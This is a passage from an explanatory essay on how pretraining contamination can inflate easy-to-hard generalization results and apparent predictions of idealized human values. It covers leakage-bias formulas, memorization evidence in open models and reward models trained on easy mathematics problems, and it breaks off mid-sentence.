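# Pretraining contamination as an explanation of easy-to-hard generalization and of apparent value extrapolation in language models

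## Background: hard questions, idealized values and what a model has already read

Pretraining contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close equivalents in the text a language model learned from. It matters for two claims about such models. The first, which experiments support, is that a model trained only on easy questions often answers hard ones well. The second, so far mostly a hope, is that if a model correctly predicts what people think after a little reflection on their values, perhaps people could also trust its predictions about where much longer reflection would lead. In both cases, the model may answer correctly because it has already read the answers.

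### School questions and college questions

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it processes an enormous corpus of web pages, books, papers and forum threads and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next piece of text well. "Reading" is loose shorthand for this process. The model doesn't keep a copy of the corpus to consult, but its weights retain enough of some passages for it to reproduce them.

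After pretraining, developers finetune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with correct answers.

Suppose a researcher shows a pretrained model ten high-school physics questions with answers, about braking cars and falling stones. The researcher then asks a college question: by what factor does the lowest energy of a particle in a one-dimensional box change if the box's width is halved? The energy rises fourfold, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the width. The school questions don't teach this, so if the model answers correctly, it learned the quantum mechanics in pretraining. The ten examples only got it to use that knowledge. Getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, without teaching it anything new, is called elicitation.

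Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran experiments of this kind on open models, using high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. They found a good deal of easy-to-hard generalization, their term for good performance on hard questions after training only on easy ones. They use "finetuning" broadly, for any way of fitting a pretrained model to data, including putting ten examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, and training the model on 160 examples. With so little data, new learning is an unlikely explanation. Hase and colleagues favor elicitation and do not conclude that the models learned entirely new skills.

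### Idealized values

Some hard questions in ethics concern what a person really values. A person's current desires may rest on a false belief or on never having thought the matter through. Idealized values are what a person or group would value after better information, reasoning and reflection. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the most influential theories that ground a person's good in that person's own desires appeal to idealized desires.

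The version best known in discussions of AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes it as the aim for a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in fact in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to get box B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humankind. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and it guides action only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Yudkowsky also grades extrapolations by their distance from the present person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance,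 he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people acting on a friend's behalf should usually stop at short distance.

In ideal adviser theories, the improved thinker advises the actual person. Railton presents one in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), a collection that opens with his 1986 essay "Moral Realism". He takes an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with full factual information, unlimited powers of imagination and no lapses in reasoning from ends to means. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want in A's actual circumstances. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.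 In 1952, Roderick Firth had proposed a similar but more idealized figure for moral judgments in general. On his account, to apply a moral term to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, and Firth accepted that a plausible description of one would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe quotes that line in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* to argue for a more human observer. Philosophers still dispute Railton's version too, as Zhuang does in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

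Reflective equilibrium is a method of moral reasoning that the political philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the outcome. She looks for general principles that fit them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they agree. Narrow reflective equilibrium only smooths out irregularities in her initial views. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls endorsed, she also considers every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may give up any of her initial judgments in the process, and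 may form views on matters about which she had none.

### Why anyone would ask a language model

Nobody can become Lonnie-Plus or fully reach wide reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of wide reflective equilibrium impossibly demanding, and Rawls claimed only to have moved closer to it. Anyone who wants to act on idealized values therefore has to estimate them. Yudkowsky's proposal gave that job to an imagined machine that worked from a complete readout of a person's brain, or at least an approximate model of the mind. Language models start from something easier to obtain, which is what people have written. In March 2023 the alignment researcher Leike published a proposal for importing society's values in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, with a subtitle about building towards coherent extrapolated volition with language models.

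In practice, advanced AIs will also have to apply human concepts to situations no human has faced, as Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. His main example is manipulation. An AI far better than people at predicting how they will respond to each phrasing of a question will constantly have to decide which phrasings are fair. It often cannot settle this by asking them, because how it asks would steer their answer. Carlsmith wants such an AI to extend the concept of manipulation in ways humans would endorse on reflection, which requires some grasp of where their reflection would lead.

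*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a reason for optimism that the prediction is feasible. People want some things for the sake of others, so an observer who knows a few of a person's values can infer more of them. This is how anyone can be confident that strangers would want to avoid a kind of catastrophe that has never happened and that nobody has expressed a preference about. A more skeptical paper, *Position* (2026), shares the aim of looking past people's present preferences but objects that coherent extrapolated volition requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes basing alignment first on things people can check today, such as accuracy.

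### The argument by analogy

Nobody can check a predicted endpoint of reflection. Easy-to-hard generalization seems to offer a way around this problem, by the following argument.

1. Models trained on easy questions, whose answers people can check, often do well on hard questions.
2. People can also check the results of short reflection. Researchers can survey a group, give its members balanced briefing and time for discussion, survey them again and compare the second set of answers with what a model predicted. (A deliberative poll does this with a representative sample.)
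3. Nobody can check the results of long reflection, such as decades of study and argument by everyone concerned.
4. So if a model does well on short reflection, it is probably about right on long reflection too.

In Yudkowsky's terms, people would validate the model at short distance and then rely on it at medium distance or beyond.

This argument is an analogy, and it has a weakness even without contamination. The "hard" questions in premise 1 are hard for most people, but they all have answer keys, which were needed to score the models. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to questions that people can't answer reliably with almost any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific questions. Long reflection about values seems much more like working on an unsolved question than taking a college exam. It may be even harder, because scientists eventually get data,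 while Carlsmith notes that people never get such feedback in ethics. We can observe which views people come to share over time, but this doesn't tell us whether those views are right, and he doubts that every such question has an objectively correct answer.

Still, the argument has some force. A model that tracked how people's views change when they learn more would have learned something real about reflection, and it would be odd if that skill vanished once the reflection became too long to observe. The argument's strength depends on whether the model's successes come from such a skill.

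### The rival explanation

A confound is a second factor that is present alongside the supposed cause of a result and could produce the same result by itself. If a school changes its textbook and its teacher in the same year and grades go up, the grades alone do not show which change helped.

For the physics questions, the supposed cause is a general ability that the easy examples elicit and that carries over to harder material. The confound is that the college questions and their answers may have been in the pretraining corpus. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify that their test questions were absent from the training data of the open models they used, so they could not be certain that the models were generalizing rather than reporting memorized answers. Comparing a model given school questions with one given college questions does not remove the problem, because both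 started from the same pretraining. Describing the effect as "elicitation" does not resolve it either, since ten easy examples could draw out a skill in quantum mechanics or just as well the memorized answer "fourfold".

The other half of the analogy has the same weakness, both in the check on short reflection and in the long reflection itself. If a model was trained on the published results of a deliberative poll, a correct "prediction" of them shows only recall. Philosophers have also spent careers on abortion, punishment and the treatment of animals, and have published their conclusions. A model that gives a thoughtful answer about what people would conclude after decades of thought may be repeating those conclusions. That could still be useful, and whether it is a legitimate route to idealized values is a separate dispute, but it is no evidence that the model can go further than the philosophers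 did. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay raised a similar worry, that an AI may seem philosophically competent yet lack important parts of human philosophy.

Human writing also makes the project look promising. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says it expects their reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in their training. However, the same text also supplies many of the conclusions.

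### Three things a corpus can hold

Saying that a model "had read about" a question can mean several things, and they do not all damage a test in the same way. The table lists them for the particle in a box and for a deliberative poll on a carbon tax, where the model must predict how support changes after briefing and discussion.

| What the corpus holds | Particle in a box | Poll on a carbon tax |
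|---|---|---|
| The test item itself | The exact question on a quiz site, with its answer | The organizers' report, with support before and after |
| An equivalent in other words | A forum thread on what happens to a trapped electron's lowest energy when its trap becomes half as wide | A news story that describes the shift in opinion |
| General knowledge that makes the item easy | A textbook chapter that derives the energy formula | Years of writing on carbon taxes, from which one could guess how briefing would move people |

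Only the first two are contamination in the strict sense. Researchers call the second a semantic duplicate, meaning a training text with the same content as a test item but different wording. A search for matching strings of words finds the quiz page but can miss the forum thread.

Learning from a textbook chapter is not cheating, for a student or a model, and the model's score is still a fair measure of how well it handles questions on subjects that textbooks cover. But the argument by analogy concerns cases beyond the corpus, and for those, training on the chapter weakens the evidence almost as much as training on the leaked answer. A model that answers the question about halving the box correctly after training on many derivations of the formula has given little evidence about how it would handle physics that nobody has worked out. Likewise, a model that predicts how briefing changes people's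 opinions on carbon taxes, a subject they have written about a great deal, may be no guide to what they would conclude about manipulation by an AI far more capable than themselves.

General knowledge is not a defect here. The inference from known values to unknown ones that *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes has to start from something known, and a person who reflects on a new problem also starts from what she has read. Using questions written after the model's training cutoff leaves the textbook in the training data but usually excludes the quiz page and the forum thread, though older equivalents may remain.

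## How overlap with training data biases a measured score

A test score is normally used to estimate performance on a wider set of questions, called the target questions. A researcher who gives a model 200 physics questions wants to know how well it would answer physics questions in general, or at least the kind that matters to her. Leakage bias is the error in this estimate that arises because questions in the model's training data are easier for it and make up a larger share of the test than of the target questions.

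### An invented example

A training corpus covers a question if it contains that question, or a close equivalent, with the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus covers 10% of the target questions but 60% of the test questions, because test writers often take their questions from the same public websites that corpora largely come from. The model answers 90% of covered questions correctly and 60% of the others.

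| | Target questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered by the corpus | 10% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60 = 63% | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% |

The measured score is 78% and the true figure is 63%. The gap between them is the product of two differences:

leakage bias = (covered share of test − covered share of target) × (accuracy on covered questions − accuracy on others)

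= (0.6 − 0.1) × (90 − 60) = 15 points

Contamination can inflate real scores by this much. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) puts the reported inflation at a few to twenty accuracy points.

The bias is the product of two differences, so it is zero when either difference is zero. If the model does no better on covered questions than on others, no amount of overlap biases the score. The bias is also zero if the corpus covers the same share of the test as of the target, even if the corpus contains some of the test answers.

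On a hard test, a small overlap can account for most of the score. Suppose the corpus covers 10% of the test questions and none of the target questions, and the model answers every covered question correctly but only 2% of the rest. It scores 11.8% on the test, although its true score on the target questions is 2%. About 85% of its correct answers come from the covered questions, so reporting only that a tenth of the questions overlap would be accurate but misleading.

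The formula holds whether the model does better on the covered questions because it memorized them or for some other reason. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contamination, points out that easy items are plausibly more likely to recur online, and a model might do well on them without having read them. The paper proposes comparing seen and unseen items of similar difficulty, with difficulty estimated from other models that are older than the test or have verified clean corpora. In the invented example, the score is 15 points too high in either case, but if the covered questions are simply easier, deleting them from the corpus wouldn't make the model worse at them.

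### The general condition

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, prove a more general version of this result, in which each text has its own chance of being in the corpus and its own prediction error, rather than belonging to one of two groups with one accuracy each. They consider researchers who use a model to predict an outcome from a text, such as whether a bill will pass from its description.

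| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r$ | One text, such as the description of a bill; $\sum_r$ adds up over all relevant texts |
| $Y_r$ | The outcome that goes with the text, such as whether the bill passed |
| $\hat m(r)$ | The model's prediction from the text |
| $\ell(Y_r, \hat m(r))$ | The loss, or penalty for error: for example, 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one |
| $D_r$ | 1 if the researcher picks the text for her test, 0 if not |
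| $T$, $t$, $t_r$ | $T$ is the list of what the corpus contains, which the researcher treats as uncertain; $t$ is the actual list; $t_r$ is its entry for text $r$, 1 if the corpus contains it and 0 if not |
| $Q$, $\mathbb{E}_Q$ | $Q$ gives the probabilities of each combination of $D$ and $T$; $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average under $Q$ |
| $q_r^{T}(t_r)$ | The probability that text $r$ has the corpus status $t_r$ |
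| $q_r^{T\mid D}(t_r)$ | The same probability, given that the researcher picked the text |

Their Lemma 1 is then:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_r D_r\,\ell(Y_r,\hat m(r))\Big] = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_r D_r\,\ell(Y_r,\hat m(r)) \,\Big|\, T=t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_r D_r\Big(\frac{q_r^{T\mid D}(t_r)}{q_r^{T}(t_r)}-1\Big)\ell(Y_r,\hat m(r))\Big]$$

The left side is the loss the researcher wants to know. The first term on the right is the loss her test estimates, given the corpus the model actually learned from. The last term is the leakage bias. Ludwig and colleagues prove that the measured loss reflects the true loss if and only if this bias is zero, which is the no-training-leakage condition (equation 4 in the paper).

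In the invented example, a question has a 10% chance of being in the corpus, but a 60% chance if it is on the test. The fraction in the last term is therefore 0.6/0.1 for a covered question and 0.4/0.9 for any other, and subtracting 1 gives brackets of 5 and −5/9. The loss is the error rate, which is 10% for covered questions and 40% for the others. Averaged over the target questions, the last term is 0.1 × 5 × 10 − 0.9 × 5/9 × 40 = −15 points. This matches the earlier gap between the measured error of 22% and the true error of 37%.

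The fraction above follows from Bayes' rule, because learning what the corpus contains changes the probability that the researcher picked each text.

Ludwig and colleagues compare the bias to omitted variable bias. Suppose people with more schooling tend to have richer parents, and having richer parents also raises earnings in other ways. A comparison of earnings by schooling that ignores parental wealth then attributes some of the effect of that wealth to schooling. The error depends on how parental wealth is associated with both schooling and earnings, and it disappears if either association is absent. In a model test, the omitted variable is whether the training corpus contained the item. It can bias the score only if it is associated with both the choice of test items and the model's performance.

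This framework does not fully account for paraphrases. It counts each distinct string as a separate text and assumes that the researcher's choice of a text is unrelated to whether the corpus contains any *other* text. That assumption fails for famous questions, which are more likely than obscure ones both to end up in a test and to have many paraphrases on the web. So finding no exact copies of the test items in a corpus is not enough to show that the score is unbiased.

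### Bills and headlines

To test whether leakage affects economic data, Ludwig and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. The model correctly predicted whether a bill passed the House in 91.2% of cases and the Senate in 92.5%. The researchers attribute this accuracy to leakage, but it is weak evidence of leakage because always predicting failure would have been more accurate. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, and GPT-4o identified only about a fifth of those that passed.

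Their better evidence comes from a completion test. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description and asked for the rest, and it reproduced 344 of them exactly. It did the same for 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, including one that ends with an analyst's new price target for Activision Blizzard, a number that would be hard to guess. Telling the model to ignore everything after the relevant date barely reduced the number of exact completions for the bills (to 330) and slightly increased it for the headlines (to 73).

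Exact completion does not quite prove that the item itself was in the corpus. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates in the remaining data, and others followed a predictable pattern. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Some of the 344 bills may also have been completed without being in the corpus, since descriptions of bills are full of stock phrases.

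There is also a gap between remembering a text and using a remembered outcome. A bill's description doesn't mention whether the bill passed, so a model could know thousands of descriptions by heart and still have nothing to help it predict. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, separate the two steps. They model a forecast as

$$\hat\mu_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

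where $\mu(X_t)$ is the best forecast from the information $X_t$ available at time $t$, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from it. $L_t$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model remembers the outcome, and $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, measures how far that memory enters its forecasts. If $\gamma$ is zero, the memory does no harm. If $\gamma L_t$ is one half, the average squared error falls to a quarter of what an honest forecaster could achieve.

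To measure $L_t$, they gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the stock rose or fell that day. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. They then asked it to judge from headlines whether news was good or bad for a stock. These judgments predicted returns better where the model's recall was stronger, with their predictive effect rising by about a third for each standard deviation of recall. In data from 2024, after the model's training cutoff, recall fell almost to zero and the pattern disappeared. This is good evidence that $\gamma$ was above zero, but the test cannot measure how large it was.

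### Ways to remove the bias

The remedies that Ludwig and colleagues recommend all ensure that the choice of test items gives no information about what the corpus contains. The most obvious is to use a model with published weights and test it only on documents that appeared after the weights were published. The corpus cannot contain such a document, whether or not the researcher picks it. Documents that have never been public, such as a court's case notes, can serve the same purpose if the researcher can vouch for their history.

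Random sampling, by contrast, leaves the overlap in place. Suppose a researcher has a complete collection of economics papers from 2000 to 2020 and wants to predict citations from abstracts. If she draws her test papers at random, the training corpus covers about the same share of her sample as of the whole collection. In the invented example, a random sample of the target questions would be about 10% covered and would give a score of about 63%. That score is correct for the target as a whole, including the part the model has read, but it does not measure how the model would do on the rest.

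If a researcher tests the model on every paper in the collection, there is no sampling bias, but Ludwig and colleagues say the results then support only descriptive conclusions about that collection.

They advise against closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A stated knowledge cutoff may be wrong, and a company may keep finetuning its model after release. They cite Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who found that GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt changed from month to month without any announced update. Using a closed model can also create new leakage, since the company may train later models on test questions that researchers send it.

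### Secret corpora

A researcher who wants to compute the leakage bias with the simple formula needs four numbers: the covered share of the test, the covered share of the target, the model's accuracy on covered questions, and its accuracy on uncovered ones. If the corpus is open, she can search it for copies and paraphrases of each test question. If it is secret, she can't sort the questions into covered and uncovered, so she has only the overall score and none of the four numbers.

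A score of 78% is compatible with a wide range of true accuracies. If the model read none of the test during training, its true accuracy may be 78%. In the invented example, it is 63%. If the corpus covered exactly the 78% of questions that the model answered correctly, the model's accuracy on questions it hasn't read could be zero.

Developers are unlikely to fill this gap soon. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 41, down 17 points in a year, and companies tended to do poorly on the indicators about training data. The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about their data, but as Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, the laws require summaries. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers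 are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the summary required by the European Union. California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A researcher could not tell from a summary that names a web crawl and its dates whether the crawl included a particular test question.

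Indirect tests help only a little. Gao and colleagues' method needs no access to the corpus, but it gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. Other tests compare a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on rephrased ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* objects that nobody knows how much contamination such tests can detect, so a negative result is impossible to interpret. The same paper reports that contamination rarely changes how models rank. That helps someone choosing between two models, but not someone deciding whether to trust either of them on questions that nobody has answered.

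### Judgments that nobody has reached

No text can contain a judgment that no one has yet reached, such as what people would conclude after decades of reflection, so the share of covered cases for such a target is zero. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the bias grows to (0.6 − 0) × (90 − 60) = 18 points, and the relevant score is 60%, the accuracy on uncovered questions.

Even 60% may be too optimistic. The researcher measured it on questions with answer keys, and many of these resemble questions the corpus covers. The simple formula assumes that a model does equally well on all uncovered questions, but there's no particular reason to expect it to do as well on questions no one has solved yet.

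Random sampling does not help with judgments that people have not reached, because nobody can look up the answers. Lemma 1 cannot be applied either, since without an outcome $Y_r$ there is no loss to average. But for short reflection, researchers can collect outcomes, for instance with a deliberative poll.

Ludwig and colleagues come closest to this situation when they discuss models that propose new research hypotheses. To estimate how much education raises earnings, economists look for a factor that affects how long people stay in school but doesn't otherwise affect their pay. Distance to the nearest college is a well-known candidate. A model trained on text about it may suggest it when asked, and a researcher who didn't recognize the idea would overestimate the model's ability to find such factors in new settings.

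Ludwig and colleagues also consider concepts so abstract that a researcher cannot say what a correct measurement would be. The researcher could define such a concept as whatever a particular model outputs, which would make the measurements valid by definition. Ludwig and colleagues reject this, partly because they found that different models and prompts can give estimates with opposite signs. The same objection applies to defining idealized values as whatever a model predicts people would value. Under that definition, the prediction could never be wrong, and rewording the prompt could change people's idealized values.

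## What easy-to-hard experiments found and how stored knowledge can produce it

The best-known evidence of easy-to-hard generalization comes from Hase and colleagues, who studied how to train a model to do well on problems that are slow, expensive or nearly impossible for people to label correctly. This is part of what AI safety researchers call the scalable oversight problem. The problem arises well before AI becomes superhuman, since even physicists with doctorates get up to 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong.

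### What ten easy examples can do

Hase and colleagues used four public sets of questions.

| Question set | Content | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | US school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | Science and mathematics exams | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no trivia that requires combining facts | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts |
| GSM8k | Grade-school word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |

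The experiments used seven measures of hardness across these sets. Six described difficulty for people: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering up to evaluating), question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how badly a group of smaller language models did on the question.

Their main model was Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They tested it on hard questions under three conditions: with no examples, with easy examples, and with hard examples. The examples were either eight or ten in the prompt or 160 for actual training. They then computed the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

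$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is the model's accuracy on the *hard* test questions, and "Unsupervised" is its accuracy with no examples. An SGR of 100% means easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means easy examples didn't help at all. With examples in the prompt, SGR was 96–100% on ARC, 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8k and 72% on StrategyQA. Hase and colleagues summarize their results as an SGR of 70–100%.

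SGR is a share of a gap, and the gap is often small. On the full question sets, ten randomly chosen examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC and from 48.3% to 56.8% on MMLU, so the model had most of its ability on these tests before it saw any examples. A small gap also makes the ratio noisy. With 95% confidence intervals, SGR is 97% plus or minus 59 points for college questions in MMLU, and 72% plus or minus 93 points for StrategyQA, whose interval includes zero. The school-grade result on ARC is much more precise, at 96% plus or minus 10 points. The intervals also narrow when the researchers score all the test questions, but then the test includes easier questions too.

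SGR also depends on how far apart the easy and hard questions are. SGR on the college questions was 74% when the prompt contained eighth-grade science questions and 57% when it contained third-grade ones. It's still surprising that third-grade questions help this much with college exams, but predicting the results of long reflection would require a model to cross a far larger gap.

### Elicitation, format and memory

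Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead a model to give correct answers generally, perhaps by drawing on an internal representation of truth that works the same way at every level of difficulty. Later work on training without human labels fits the idea that finetuning mostly draws out what a model already has. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers had a model label examples itself by searching for a set of labels that were consistent and predicted one another. They used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. If a model can do without human labels, easy labels probably weren't teaching it much, though this evidence also doesn't show whether the model relied on skill or memory.

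Another possible explanation is that the examples only teach the format of the test, such as choosing one of four options. To check this, Hase and colleagues compared prompts made of real questions, either easy or hard, with prompts that had the right format but trivial content, including a question about the color of the sky on a sunny day. Accuracy on hard questions depended on which questions the prompt contained, so format wasn't all that mattered. On StrategyQA, hard examples in the correct format didn't help Llama-2-70b at all when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

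This is good evidence against format learning, but not against memorization. A real exam question in the prompt resembles the web pages where exam questions appear much more than a question about the sky does, so it may be a better cue for a memorized answer as well as for a skill. To address memorization, Hase and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with test questions that are private or newer than the model's training data.

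### How memorized answers change SGR

All three accuracies in SGR come from the same pretrained model and the same test questions. Contamination therefore cancels out if the model gives memorized answers equally often under all three conditions, but not if finetuning is what brings those answers out.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 40% of questions it has never seen correctly with no examples, 45% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, so its SGR is 5/20, or 25%. Now suppose it has memorized the answers to half of the test.

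| Questions | Unsupervised | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 45 | 60 | 25% |
| Memorized, surfacing only after finetuning | 60 | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| **Half clean, half surfacing only after finetuning** | 50 | 67.5 | 75 | **70%** |
| Memorized, surfacing without finetuning | 90 | 90 | 90 | Undefined |
| **Half clean, half surfacing without finetuning** | 65 | 67.5 | 75 | **25%** |

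In the first mixed test, finetuning on either easy or hard examples prompts the model to give the answers it has memorized. Easy examples then look nearly as good as hard ones, and SGR rises from 25% to 70%, the bottom of the range Hase and colleagues report. In the second mixed test, the model gives its memorized answers from the start. All three accuracies go up, but SGR doesn't change.

The reason is that SGR for a mixed test is a weighted average. Each group of questions counts in proportion to its size and to the gap between its hard and unsupervised scores. In the first mixed test, the clean questions have a gap of 20 points and an SGR of 25%, while the memorized ones have a gap of 30 points and an SGR of 100%:

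$$\frac{20 \times 25\% + 30 \times 100\%}{20 + 30} = 70\%$$

Memorized answers that surface immediately have a gap of zero, so they get no weight.

Contamination could even lower SGR. If only hard examples brought out the memorized answers, the contaminated questions would score 60, 60 and 90, and SGR for the mixed test would be 10%. Memorization inflates SGR when finetuning brings out the memorized answers and easy examples do this well.

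### Does finetuning release memorized answers?

One result from Hase and colleagues looks a lot like the 60/90/90 pattern. They repeated the StrategyQA experiment with Mixtral-8x7b and Alibaba's Qwen-72b. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen got about 85% of the hard questions right whether the examples were easy or hard. Without examples it scored below 70%, and the other two models scored below 70% in every condition. Hase and colleagues conclude that Qwen was apparently trained on StrategyQA data with the reasoning written out.

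Stronger evidence comes from reinforcement learning on later Qwen models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for some of them and becomes more likely to give answers of that kind. Researchers had noticed that Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. To check whether test questions had been memorized, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without having seen the whole question. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On a newer set of problems,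 LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers it could not have read. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards didn't. If random rewards had helped earlier because Qwen is generally strong in mathematics, they should have helped here too.

Memory is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models, which had not yet been trained to hold conversations, did much worse when problems were presented in the standard chat format. Part of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning came from regaining the performance lost to this format.

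In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside a model as it is trained with incorrect rewards. Qwen assigned higher probability to the right answers on MATH-500 but got worse at predicting the text of the problems, while Llama got worse at both. They traced the effect in Qwen mainly to layers 18–20, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there. However, they counted any question that went from wrong to right as "leaked", which assumes part of the conclusion. This matters because accuracy also rose slightly on their control, LiveMathBench, which they consider clean, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and latent ability, so training with meaningless rewards can apparently bring out real skill as well as memorized answers.

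So the 60/90/90 pattern can happen, but these experiments don't show how much of the 70–100% result it explains. They use newer models and a different kind of training than Hase and colleagues did, whose main model was Llama-2. Llama-2's successor showed little sign of having memorized MATH-500, but Wu and colleagues did not run their completion test on ARC, MMLU, StrategyQA or GSM8k.

### Learning to grade on easy problems

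A model can also judge solutions instead of writing them. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) hypothesized in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that skill at checking solutions would carry over to hard problems better than skill at finding them.

The experiments used MATH, the collection of 12,500 competition problems from which MATH-500 comes. Its problems are divided into five levels of difficulty. The models got solutions to the easy problems, levels 1–3, but only the questions for levels 4–5. Models trained to write solutions scored slightly lower when the hard solutions were left out. The larger version of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, scored 35.4% on MATH-500 after training on solutions from all levels and 32.2% after training on only the easy ones.

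They then trained reward models, which score solutions, on easy problems only. Their best design scored every step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. For each test problem, Llemma wrote up to 1,024 solutions, the reward model scored them, and they chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. The larger model reached 52.5% with this method. With a simple majority vote over 256 solutions, it never exceeded 46.4%, even when trained on all levels. The advantage over majority voting was greater on the harder problems, which is the best evidence in the paper that a reward model trained on easy problems can also judge solutions to harder ones.

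Sun and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, and a smaller Llemma model reached 34.0%, slightly above the previous best result of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels. Reinforcement learning helped mainly on the easier problems. It raised the model's accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1–3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4–5, or about three more of the roughly 260 problems at those levels.

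The approach also worked for programming. When a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 candidate programs, the larger model completely solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 6.0%.

Sun and colleagues chose not to report SGR because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on everything, which would put SGR above 100%.

Memorization could also help a reward model grade solutions. If a problem and its answer appeared in the pretraining data, the model may give a high score to a solution that ends in the right number, even if it can't evaluate the argument. MATH had been public since 2021, and Llemma had extra pretraining in mathematics. The experiment cannot show whether the reward model evaluated the reasoning in hard solutions or only recognized their answers.

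### Hard for people and hard for models

Grade levels and expert ratings describe what people find difficult. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let the models' own mistakes define difficulty instead. For each of six question sets, they collected published results for between 4,354 and 5,870 language models. They analyzed these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. In the version they used, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

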